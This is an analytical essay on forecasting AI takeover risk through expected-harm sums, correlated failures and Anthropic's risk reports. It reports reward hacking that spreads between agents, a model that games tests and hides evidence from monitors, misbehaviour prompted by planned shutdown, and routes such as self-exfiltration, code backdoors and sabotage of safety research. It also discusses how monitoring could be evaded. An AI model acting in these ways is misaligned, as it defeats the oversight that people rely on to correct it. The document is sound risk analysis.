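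By this reasoning, outward behaviour alone could never count in favour of a capable AI, however much it was tested. But researchers can also study a model's reasoning and internal activity, which may be harder to fake. The argument is also weaker for systems that don't plan so far ahead, and current models misbehave often enough in tests to show that testing still finds problems.

The argument is strongest for the inputs that matter most to an estimate of takeover risk. Forecasters can use the five steps for chats and coding tasks, but they can't draw a random sample of real situations where an AI could seize power, because none has occurred yet. They have to estimate a separate probability for those situations by judgement, and a long record of harmless chats should lower it only slightly.

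## Combining frequency, breadth of deployment and stakes

The expected number of misaligned responses gives equal weight to a rude answer in a customer chat and to sabotage of the next model's training. To turn this number into an estimate of harm, a forecaster multiplies the number expected in each context by the stakes there and adds up the results:

expected harm = Σ N(c) p(c) s(c)

Here N(c) is the exposure in context c, p(c) is the misbehaviour rate and s(c) is the stakes of one misaligned response. The stakes can be measured in dollars or lives. For an estimate of takeover risk, they are the probability that one such response leads to permanent human disempowerment. Every context has to use the same unit.

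Banks estimate loan losses in much the same way, by multiplying the chance of default by the amount owed and by the share of it they would lose. The Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) adapt this method to a single AI agent in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", meaning the records, accounts, systems or money it could reach.

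### An example with three contexts

The figures below are for a hypothetical model used in three contexts over a year. An "act" is a misaligned, power-seeking response.

| Context | Exposure | Misbehaviour rate | Expected acts | Stakes of one act | Risk of disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer chats | 10 billion | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 10^14 |
| Coding for other companies | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 10^13 | 1 in 10 billion |
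| AI development | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 10.1 billion | | 11,010 | | About 1 in 10,000 |

AI development accounts for ten of the 11,010 acts and all but about a millionth of the risk. Stopping all misbehaviour in chats would prevent 91% of the acts but lower the risk by one part in ten billion. Halving the rate of misbehaviour in AI development would prevent five acts and halve the risk.

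Averaging across all contexts would hide this. The model's overall misbehaviour rate is about 1.1 in a million, and the average stakes per input are about 1 in 100 billion. Multiplying total exposure by these two averages gives a risk of about 1 in 9 million. This is about 900 times too low because the context with the highest stakes also has the highest misbehaviour rate.

### Putting a number on the stakes

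Nobody can measure these stakes, because no act by an AI has ever led to human disempowerment. A forecaster can only split the path to disempowerment into steps and estimate the probability of each. For AI development, they might give an act a 10% chance of succeeding, a successful act a 1% chance of not being detected and reversed in time, and the power gained a 1% chance of then growing into permanent disempowerment. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that the act leads to permanent disempowerment.

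Nagaraj and Lee treat the middle step as a recovery rate, which is the probability of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the probability of repairing it once detected. They also advise counting the access an agent could gain under stress, including permissions it holds but does not normally use. For example, an agent that has only edited one folder may still have a password that opens the whole server.

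For the last step, Carlsmith lists things that would help a system turn an attempt to gain power into lasting control, such as secrecy, computing power, money, human labour and automated factories. He thinks this step is hard even for very capable systems. A system chatting with a customer has almost none of these resources, while one working inside an AI company may have a great deal of computing power and, if it is like the invented System B, some influence over the next model's goals.

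A little doubt about a very small figure can dominate the estimate. A forecaster might be 99% sure that an act in the coding context has stakes of 1 in 10^13, but think there is a 1% chance that it is as dangerous as an act in AI development. The expected stakes are then about 1 in 10 million. With 1,000 expected acts, coding adds a risk of 1 in 10,000 and doubles the total. The conclusion that AI development carries nearly all the risk therefore depends on how confident the forecaster is that the other contexts are harmless.

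### Why an average rate is not enough

A forecaster is also unsure of the misbehaviour rate, and the average of the possible rates is not enough to determine the risk. Suppose a model is used 10,000 times, with stakes of 0.1% per act of misbehaviour. One forecaster may be certain that the misbehaviour rate is 0.1%. Another may think that training nearly always works perfectly, but that one time in a thousand it produces a model that misbehaves on every use. The average rate is 0.1% for both forecasters.

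The table adds two cases in between. Its last column applies if, instead, no single act can cause a catastrophe but 1,000 acts together would.

| Misbehaviour rate | Chance of any act | Risk if each act has a 0.1% chance of causing catastrophe | Risk if catastrophe takes 1,000 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% in every world | Nearly 100% | 1% | Almost zero |
| 1% in one world in 10, zero in the rest | 10% | 0.95% | Almost zero |
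| 10% in one world in 100, zero in the rest | 1% | 0.63% | 0.5% |
| 100% in one world in 1,000, zero in the rest | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the first row, each use has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe (0.1% of 0.1%), so the chance over 10,000 uses is about 1%. In the last row, a catastrophe is almost certain in the bad world, where the model acts 10,000 times, but the chance of being in that world is only 0.1%.

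The expected-harm formula gives 10,000 × 0.1% × 0.1% = 1% for every row, which is ten times too high for the last row. The formula counts ten takeovers in the bad world, but humanity can lose control permanently only once. The formula does work for harms that add up. If each act cost $100, the expected cost would be $1,000 in every row. For a one-off catastrophe, the forecaster should work out the chance of at least one successful act within each possible world, then average those chances, weighting each world by its probability. This gives nearly the same answer as the formula when the risk is small in every world, as in the example with three contexts if its rates are known.

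The results are very different if a catastrophe takes 1,000 acts, for instance because many copies would have to seize computers at once. With a rate of 0.1% in every world, the model will commit about ten acts, and its chance of reaching 1,000 is less than 1 in 10^1,500. With a 100% rate in one world in a thousand, the risk is still 0.1%. The risk is highest in the third row, where the model in the bad world would commit 1,000 acts on average and has about an even chance of reaching the threshold.

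Scattered failures are more dangerous than linked ones if a single act is enough for a takeover, because they give the model more separate chances. If a takeover would need many acts, scattered failures are nearly harmless, and the danger comes from whatever makes copies of the model fail together.

### What makes failures happen together

The most basic reason that copies of a model tend to fail together is that they have the same weights. A flaw left by training is in every copy, so running more copies does not average it out. Nagaraj and Lee illustrate this with a simulation of customer-service agents that each cause an average loss of $59. They calculate how much a company would have to set aside per agent to cover all but the worst 1% of outcomes. For a single agent, the amount is $2,245. For 256 agents that fail independently, it falls to $153 each, because small losses from some agents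 offset large losses from others. For 256 agents that share a model, it falls only to $782 each. The parameters are illustrative, but the average loss per agent is the same in all three cases, and the two groups of 256 differ only in how their failures are linked.

Using models from several companies may help less than hoped. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had people independently write programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models, and also found substantial overlap in the failures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language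 Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

How closely two models' failures are correlated may depend more on their capability than on their provider. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies had more closely correlated failures than two weak models from the same company. These findings all concern mistakes, though, and models that make the same mistakes don't necessarily share a tendency to seek power.

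Copies with the same flaw may still fail at different times unless something sets them off together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one hostile prompt or unfamiliar situation can trigger every agent built on the same model. News could also be a trigger. If a newspaper reported that a company planned to retire its model, every copy with web access might read about it on the same morning. This is plausible because most of the production models in the AM-BENCH tests misbehaved more often after discovering a threat such as their own planned shutdown. If all the copies were triggered together, 10,000 tasks would be closer to a single trial than to 10,000 independent ones.

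Agents can also copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this by giving AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

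Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, while 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the other agents. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose to 30% after three rounds. When they posted warnings that the test was faulty, it rose only to 12%.

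Part of the gap between 44% and 2% may instead arise because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat will also tempt its neighbours. But Vaid also found a large effect in other experiments that controlled what agents saw. When a shared record included one teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted, GPT-4.1 cheated in 86% of runs, up from 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra in 58%, up from 17%.

Cheating on a test gets bad code accepted but gives the agent no new access or resources, so it is not power-seeking. All the tasks were of one kind, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. In the networks, none of the agents cheated on a second problem. Still, the study establishes that an agent's misbehaviour rate can depend heavily on what other agents have done, so testing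 agents one at a time may give a rate far too low for a team.

A forecaster can account for copying with a simple correction. Let r be the average number of further acts that each act prompts. If r is below 1, each original act leads to 1/(1 − r) acts in total, including itself. That is two acts when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. If r is above 1, the behaviour can keep spreading until it runs out of agents to reach. Nagaraj and Lee's mathematical model has a similar threshold, which depends on how the agents are connected.

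A dangerous goal might spread in the same way as cheating. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a few copies of a model could pick up such a goal during unusual tasks and pass it to others through shared files or messages. As an example of a trait spreading during use, it cites the period when xAI's Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X. Redwood Research considers the spread of a dangerous goal quite unlikely for now because current models are unreliable, poor at hiding what they do and weak at long-term planning, but it expects the risk to grow.

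### Systems that wait for an opportunity

So far, the estimates have used a single number for the stakes in each context. But the stakes differ between tasks within a context, and a system that plans may choose which tasks to misbehave on. In AI development, where the system commits ten acts of misbehavior over 10,000 tasks, suppose that an act on any of ten particular tasks would have a 1% chance of leading to disempowerment, and that an act on any other task would be harmless. The average stakes per task are then 1 in 100,000, as in the table.

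If the model misbehaves at random on one task in 1,000, it probably won't misbehave on any of the ten openings, and the risk is 1 in 10,000. If it misbehaves on all ten openings and no other tasks, the risk is nearly 10%. The exposure, the misbehaviour rate and the average stakes per task are the same in both cases, but the risk is almost 1,000 times higher in the second.

In statistical terms, the average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

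average of m × s = (average of m) × (average of s) + covariance of m and s

m is the probability of a misaligned response to a given task, and s is the stakes of that response. The formula for expected harm is correct only if s(c) is the average stakes of the acts a model would commit, not of the tasks it receives. For the model that waits, this average is 1%, not 1 in 100,000.

Nagaraj and Lee describe the same problem in finance, where it is called wrong-way risk. In their simulation, an outside attack makes an agent more likely to do harm and also makes the harm larger and harder to reverse. Multiplying the separate averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure is $1,775, or 2.1 times as much. Attacks occur in 3% of sessions but account for 98% of the worst 1%. The link between the likelihood and severity of harm could be much stronger for an AI that chooses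 when to act, because the opportunity itself would be its reason for acting.

Carlsmith expects the link to depend on how capable a system is. For weaker systems, which misbehave more often where people will catch them, the covariance could even be negative, making the simple estimate too high. Capable systems with long-term objectives might behave well for years after deployment because the risk of getting caught outweighs what they could gain. That could change if, for example, other misaligned systems caused enough disruption to make an attempt to gain power worthwhile.

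How long a system waits before misbehaving also depends on its goals. Redwood Research suggests that an AI whose goals are limited to its current task may take more risks, because it has no later chance to wait for. Its misbehavior would probably appear in the records long before it did serious damage. A system with a goal that outlasts the task might leave no trace until it had a good opportunity to act.

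The number of openings is easier to control. Carlsmith distinguishes between controlling what a system is able to do and controlling what it has an incentive to do. With a contractor, for example, he would withhold access to the company's bank account and also rely on the law to make theft unattractive. In the example, removing five of the ten openings would halve the risk from the model that waits, whatever its objectives. Better monitoring might also deter that model, but only while it expected to be caught.

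### Correction after small failures

Frequent misbehaviour can make a catastrophe less likely if people notice it early and fix the cause. Take a model that would commit 1,000 acts over the period of an estimate, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to disempowerment. Without any correction, the risk is about 1%. Now suppose that each act also has a 10% chance of prompting a lasting fix. If s is the chance that an act leads to disempowerment and d is the chance that it leads to a fix, then

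P(disempowerment before a fix) = s / (s + d)

provided the acts could continue indefinitely. With these numbers, the model commits about ten acts before the fix, and the risk is about 0.01%. Doubling its misbehaviour rate would hardly change this, because the fix would just come sooner.

Anthropic relies on an argument of this kind in its August 2026 risk report, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. Anthropic argues that a model causing harm would probably make several attempts, and that many of these would happen where Anthropic monitors its models. It expects that the monitors would probably detect at least one attempt and that the company would then be likely to limit the damage. The argument covers reversible threats from models used inside the company. The assumption of several attempts is weakest for a model that makes a single attempt at a moment of its choosing.

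Carlsmith calls early, containable failures "warning shots". He expects serious ones to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the US to cut back on nuclear power. But he gives several reasons why this may not be enough. A penalty for lying may teach a system to tell only the lies that people can't detect. Warnings may become rarer as systems become more capable, which people could mistake for success. Some developers may carry on regardless, and if capabilities advance very quickly, there will be less time to learn from each failure.

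Catching a failure may not stop it from spreading, either. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat there, 59 cheated.

Correction also takes time. If a news event set off all 1,000 acts within an hour, nobody could fix the model after the tenth, and the risk would go back up to about 1%. In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano includes this condition in his definition of a low-stakes situation. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. This definition excludes any situation in which AI systems could quickly seize resources or corrupt their own retraining.

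Christiano makes this precise with three quantities. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the outcome, k the number of decisions a system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results, and T the total number of decisions. In the low-stakes setting, the goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to grow no faster than

ρ × k × √T

If T quadruples, this limit only doubles, so the limit on the average loss per decision halves. The product ρk is roughly the damage that AI systems can do before retraining, and the limit is useful only if this damage is small compared with everything at stake. Christiano acknowledges that such a limit is mathematically guaranteed only for learning problems simpler than training neural networks, though he expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

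He suggests splitting alignment roughly into a low-stakes part and a part that handles catastrophes, often called high-stakes alignment. A good average is not enough for the second part, because one decision could be irreversible. The contexts in the first example divide the same way. If a coding agent can do at most $1,000 of damage per decision and makes 10,000 decisions before retraining, the damage cannot exceed $10 million before its developers have a chance to correct it. An average rate and the expected-harm formula are adequate here. System B, which alters its successor's training data, can corrupt the retraining itself, so the forecaster needs to estimate, for each possible world, the probability that it succeeds at least once.

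A context where each decision has low stakes can still be dangerous if people can't judge what the system is doing. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change must happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI could still do enormous harm there if people could not understand the steps, because they would have no reason to retrain a system whose every step looked acceptable. In the formula for correction, d would be close to zero, and the small risks would keep adding up.

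## How Anthropic's risk reports separate pervasive from context-dependent misalignment

Anthropic assesses its own models with a calculation much like the expected-harm formula, but it rates the factors in words such as "very low" instead of numbers. In its first reports, starting in October 2025, context-dependent misalignment was a side issue. By August 2026, Anthropic was using the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment to divide up most of the risk.

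The reports are part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about dangerous AI capabilities that Anthropic (2023) first released in September 2023. An earlier version of the policy required a written case about misaligned goals once a model could automate enough AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but published a report on the model anyway because the threshold was becoming increasingly hard to rule out with confidence. Later that month, it rewrote the policy to include risk reports on all its deployed models.

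### Coherent goals in the first four reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covered the models that Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. It concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of these models taking misaligned actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Part of the case for this conclusion was that Claude Opus 4 had no dangerous goals that were stable across interactions. Anthropic (2025) found the evidence strongly reassuring about extended schemes, but less so about one-off actions.

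The difference arises because a language model usually handles each conversation separately. A scheme lasting weeks would therefore need many copies to pursue the same goal in many different contexts. If the model is misaligned in only a few of those contexts, most copies will not continue the scheme. But misalignment in one context is enough for a single harmful act, such as deleting the records of a safety test.

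In February 2026, Anthropic published a *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 and a *Risk Report* on its models in general. Both put two findings under one heading: no dangerous coherent misaligned goals, and limited context-dependent misalignment. In the report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that such goals were unlikely to arise, partly because its researchers had found it difficult to produce coherently or subtly misaligned models on purpose. It then presented its tests of the model and argued that training had done little to distort the results. It also argued that Opus 4.6 could not have undermined the tests, because the model was unreliable on complex tasks. Anthropic rated the risk as very low but not negligible.

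Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) on Claude Mythos Preview again found no dangerous coherent goals. It rated the risk as very low, but higher than for previous models.

Whether a model has coherent goals and how widely its misalignment appears are separate questions. The hypothetical System B, which corrupts its successor's training data, could pursue one goal very consistently, but only in research tasks. A model that insulted people everywhere for no purpose would be pervasively misaligned without having coherent goals. In August, Anthropic defined the two properties separately.

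### What the August report adds up

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's models up to 15 July 2026. The misalignment section deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. It defines misalignment for a single computation in a given context. According to the full definition, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave).

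This is broader than Carlsmith's definition of misaligned power-seeking because it covers bad behaviour of any kind and can apply to a model that schemes internally while its output looks harmless. Like Carlsmith's, it excludes honest mistakes.

Anthropic calls misalignment pervasive if it occurs over a broad enough range of inputs that training or testing should reveal it. Misalignment is context-dependent if it occurs only under conditions narrow enough that Anthropic could plausibly have missed it. The boundary therefore depends on the tests as well as the model. If Anthropic tested a wider range of tasks, some misalignment it now classes as context-dependent would count as pervasive without any change to the model.

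Anthropic wants to estimate the expected total of unmitigated catastrophic harm from misaligned computations in these models. It first sets aside two parts of this total. One is harm from misalignment that a person or an AI engineered on purpose, and the other is harm by any route outside a list of eight. On that list, a model might

- hold back effort across safety research, or sabotage particular pieces of it
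- hide backdoors in code for later models to use, or poison their training data
- copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside Anthropic without permission
- undermine the research of other AI developers, or the decisions of major governments.

Anthropic divides the remaining risk, from misalignment that emerges naturally and acts through one of these routes, into three terms:

covered risk = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent

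Misalignment is known if there is reason to think it likely exists. The two unknown terms include only severe misalignment, which could contribute to one of the eight routes. Each term is a product:

term = probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unmitigated

The last factor is what remains after people have detected and stopped some of the harm.

Anthropic's reports cover only its own models over a few months. They count harm that could contribute to a later catastrophe, but do not estimate existential risk or the probability that humanity permanently loses control. To use the August total in a risk decomposition like Carlsmith's, a forecaster would have to estimate that probability, then extend the result to other companies' models and to models that do not exist yet.

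Mowshowitz accepts the formulas but calls them accounting identities, which are true by definition and useful only if someone can measure the factors. Ratings in words make this harder. For example, if "very unlikely" means a 1% chance of pervasive misalignment, which would cause 100 units of harm, half of it unmitigated, that term is 0.5. If context-dependent misalignment has a 10% chance and would cause five units of harm, a fifth of it unmitigated, its term is 0.1. But if "very unlikely" means 0.1%, which Anthropic's wording also allows, the pervasive term falls to 0.05 and context-dependent misalignment becomes the larger risk.

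### The evidence for each term

| Kind of misalignment | Does it occur? | Expected harm | Would people mitigate the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has observed it | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Argued together with harm | Low, with less confidence | Likely |

Most of these ratings depend on Anthropic's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. As evidence, Anthropic reports that the models are bad at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, at leaving incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at choosing when to misbehave. If this claim is right, the lack of evidence for serious misalignment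 suggests that there is little of it. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the first one were false.

Anthropic argues that the known misalignment came from models trying too hard to complete their tasks, with no sign of a hidden aim. It makes an exception for models holding back effort, which is hard to detect. Mowshowitz finds the low rating reasonable for catastrophic harm, but says known misalignment causes plenty of smaller harm that the rating leaves out.

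The case against unknown pervasive misalignment has four parts, which Anthropic rates separately:

| Source of evidence | Pervasive misalignment is |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experiments that deliberately train models to misbehave | Somewhat unlikely |
| A review of how Anthropic trained these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

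The second part of the argument was that Anthropic's researchers had trained pervasively misaligned models only on purpose, and that these models' misbehaviour was easy to see. Anthropic became less confident in this argument after an incident at OpenAI that ended in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Anthropic combines the four parts into an overall rating of "very unlikely". The parts provide less support for one another if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose there is a 5% chance of pervasive misalignment before any checks, and each of two checks would miss it 20% of the time. Two clean results reduce the probability to about 0.2% if the misses are independent, but only to about 1% if a model that fools one check always fools the other. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones are both reliable only if a misaligned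 model could not hide its misalignment, so their errors are probably not independent.

Mowshowitz accepts this rating anyway, as long as Model 2 resembles other Claude models, because he thinks Anthropic would probably know about misalignment that appeared nearly everywhere. He is much less convinced about the third term.

### Why rarer misalignment is harder to rule out but gets a low harm rating

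For context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic uses weaker versions of the same four arguments, because tests are less likely to include the context in which the model misbehaves. A model that misbehaves on 1% of all inputs is almost certain to do so at least once in 1,000 varied tests. If it misbehaves only in a context that appears in one test in 10,000, and on 1% of inputs there, the chance that it does so at least once in 1,000 tests is about 0.1%.

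Anthropic also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe by any of the eight routes, and it doesn't think its current models are capable enough. This would be even harder for a model that is rarely misaligned. Suppose a model can copy itself to an outside computer only by taking one step in each of five sessions. If it is misaligned in 90% of sessions, chosen at random, it has a 59% chance of being misaligned in all five, compared with one in 100,000 if it is misaligned in 10%.

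This reasoning is weak because it assumes that the sessions are chosen at random. Mowshowitz points out that a model could be misaligned only when it is confident that it isn't being tested, or only when it has enough leverage to gain a lot by acting. A model with the second trigger might behave well in a million ordinary sessions but badly in all five where it has that leverage. He therefore doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, and thinks it may be more dangerous.

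He seems right about any model that can recognise an opportunity and wait for it. Anthropic argues in its defence that its models are bad at choosing when to misbehave. The low harm rating is therefore more convincing for triggers unrelated to opportunity, such as questions about fishing, than for triggers a planning system would choose.

An experiment that Mowshowitz describes from the August report gives his worry some support. Anthropic's researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek a high score on each task by whatever means worked. Where nothing suggested that anyone was grading it, the model still seemed fairly well aligned. When the researchers presented an impossible coding task as a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less, and often reasoned that the test rewarded not cheating. In other cases, when it learned that someone would check for cheating, it often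 tried to hide the evidence or override the monitor. The experiment shows that a model of about this capability can adjust its misbehaviour to how it is monitored, but it can't show how often this pattern arises by accident, because the researchers trained the model to behave this way.

The trigger's rarity also affects the third factor, because Anthropic's argument about detection assumes several attempts. If the monitors had a 30% chance of detecting each attempt, they would have a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. If the trigger were so rare that the model made only one attempt, the chance would be 30%.

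Anthropic's arguments about mitigation differ by route to harm. For irreversible harm, it argues that its staff would probably detect a model that copied itself out or kept running without permission, and limit the damage. It considers catastrophic harm less likely from customers' use than from internal use, because external use is lower in volume and more conservative, but it is less confident of stopping such harm. Mowshowitz calls the argument about escaped models "very hand-wavy" and sees no reason to assume that an escape by Model 2 would not be quite bad.

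Anthropic says only that mitigation of pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely". Mowshowitz thinks even this is too confident, because undetected pervasive misalignment would mean that Anthropic's checks had already failed, so there would be little reason to trust them to limit the harm.

### The change from "very low" to "low"

In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The most important was the AI Security Institute's July test, in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the report, and it did not release its assessment of them until October.

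Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it chose "low" because it had become less certain. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a precautionary increase that Anthropic's formal reasoning did not require.

The two positions are consistent, because a little doubt about an argument can outweigh the small risk the argument implies. An incident that surprised Anthropic is a good reason for more doubt.

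It also affects two of the three terms. Once people discover a kind of misbehaviour, it moves from the unknown terms into the known one, where Anthropic can study it. But each kind that Anthropic's own tests missed suggests that there are more to find. Anthropic lists this as a limitation in the August report, saying that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

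Mowshowitz thinks the overall risk couldn't be rated "very low", because Anthropic rated the risk from engineered misalignment as "low" and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. He leans towards "medium" for the total, but notes that Anthropic doesn't strictly define these words, so the choice depends on impressions. Someone who thinks "low" means one in 1,000 and someone who thinks it means one in 20 could both agree with the rating.

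### Whether Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour

Much of the case depends on Anthropic having noticed any serious misbehaviour. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic had already missed three of the break-ins during its hacking tests, and found them only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to search old transcripts.

A second case involved sensitive computing resources. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task, and neither that agent nor the ones it started were under automated monitoring. Staff found out when one of these agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

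These failures are consistent with the claim that the models lack covert capabilities. The break-ins were visible in the transcripts once somebody looked, and the agent that deleted the jobs did nothing to conceal it. But the failures weaken the inference that Anthropic would have seen misbehaviour because the models can't hide it, since a company can miss behaviour that nobody is hiding. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring does not cover all internal use, and says it has since introduced controls that would very likely have prevented the second case.

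Anthropic also argues that a model's ability to recognize tests only partly undermines the company's alignment assessment. Mowshowitz replies that this ability would matter much more in the case Anthropic needs to rule out, because a dangerously misaligned model has the strongest reason to behave well in tests. He also worries that developers who know what they will measure improve the measured results more than the model itself. Anthropic had Claude review the risk assessment, and Claude raised the same concern.

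A further objection is that AI systems can cause harm that nobody intends. Mowshowitz says the harm in the events at OpenAI was mostly incidental and included corruption of the training process. He also cites Nate Soares's related point that an AI could carelessly produce a misaligned system when it starts other agents or trains a new model, without itself being misaligned by Anthropic's definition. Mowshowitz also doubts that the eight routes can represent all the others. Anthropic has thought about how to block each of the eight, so its success with them is weak evidence about routes it has not considered.

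### Outside reviews and later reports

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, has reviewed several of these reports. It examined the pilot in October 2025. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, METR found the evidence on Opus 4.6 generally clear, but noted some places where more analysis would help.

METR was more critical of the February report's separate section on the risk that AI would dangerously speed up research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" risk rating. In its review of the August version, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

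The August section on misalignment received a lighter review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact or veto the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the review as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low. This agreement gives the low-risk conclusion some support, but it is not an independent check of the evidence, because the reviewers relied on Anthropic's account of what its models had done.

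In September, Anthropic described the misalignment in its cybersecurity incidents as narrow and unlikely to appear in ordinary use, which would make it context-dependent. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. It publishes full risk reports every three to six months, so the one after August's report is due between November 2026 and February 2027.

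The most similar assessment covering several companies is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers 16 February to 16 March and focuses on the risk of rogue deployments by AI agents working inside those companies. This risk corresponds most closely to one of Anthropic's eight routes.

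## Choosing between a yes-or-no premise and its replacements

Anthropic's categories describe models the company has already built and tested. A forecaster considering systems that don't exist yet has less evidence, and has to decide how detailed to make the alignment premise. The table compares four versions, from least to most detailed.

| Version of the premise | What a forecaster must estimate | What it hides | When it suits |
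|---|---|---|---|
| Any input | The chance that a system seeks power on at least one input it receives | How often it does so and what an attempt could achieve | Any single failure could be irreversible |
| High-stakes inputs only | The chance that it seeks power on at least one input where a lot is at stake | Small harms that add up, and the number of openings | One success could be enough for a takeover |
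| A few categories | The share of systems in each category and the chance of disempowerment from each | Differences within a category | Forecasts that rest on judgement |
| Sum over contexts | Exposure, misbehaviour rate and stakes in every context | How many of the numbers are guesses | A developer has logs, or the harms add up |

Carlsmith uses the any-input version of the premise. It requires only a single number, and it works as long as the forecaster estimates the later premises for exactly the systems included in that number. For very widely used systems, the premise is almost certain to hold for nearly any imperfect model, so only the later premises distinguish minor misalignment from dangerous misalignment.

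A forecaster who limits the premise to high-stakes inputs has to decide where to put the threshold. It might include any input on which an attempt to gain power would have at least a one-in-a-million chance of leading to permanent disempowerment. The invented System A, which rents a little too much computing time, then no longer counts as misaligned, while System B, which corrupts its successor's training, still does. But a threshold for single acts can miss harm that builds up. If 10,000 copies of a model each took over one computer, every act might fall below the threshold even though the total was dangerous. The forecaster therefore has to treat acts that are likely to happen together as one act.

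The full sum needs three numbers for each context, so 20 contexts need 60 numbers. Accounting for copies that fail together, or for a system that waits for an opportunity, would take more. A company can measure many of the exposures and some of the rates from its own logs, but someone forecasting to 2070 would have to make up most of the 60, including some for jobs that do not exist yet. Using a few categories is a compromise between the full sum and a single label.

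### An example with four categories

Suppose that APS systems are feasible and that there are strong incentives to build them, so Carlsmith's first two premises are true. A forecaster sorts the systems that companies would deploy into four groups, with these invented numbers:

| Category | Share of systems | Chance of disempowerment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pervasive misalignment | 5% | 60% | 3.0% |
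| Misaligned on high-stakes inputs | 15% | 30% | 4.5% |
| Misaligned on low-stakes inputs only | 60% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Aligned | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 7.8% |

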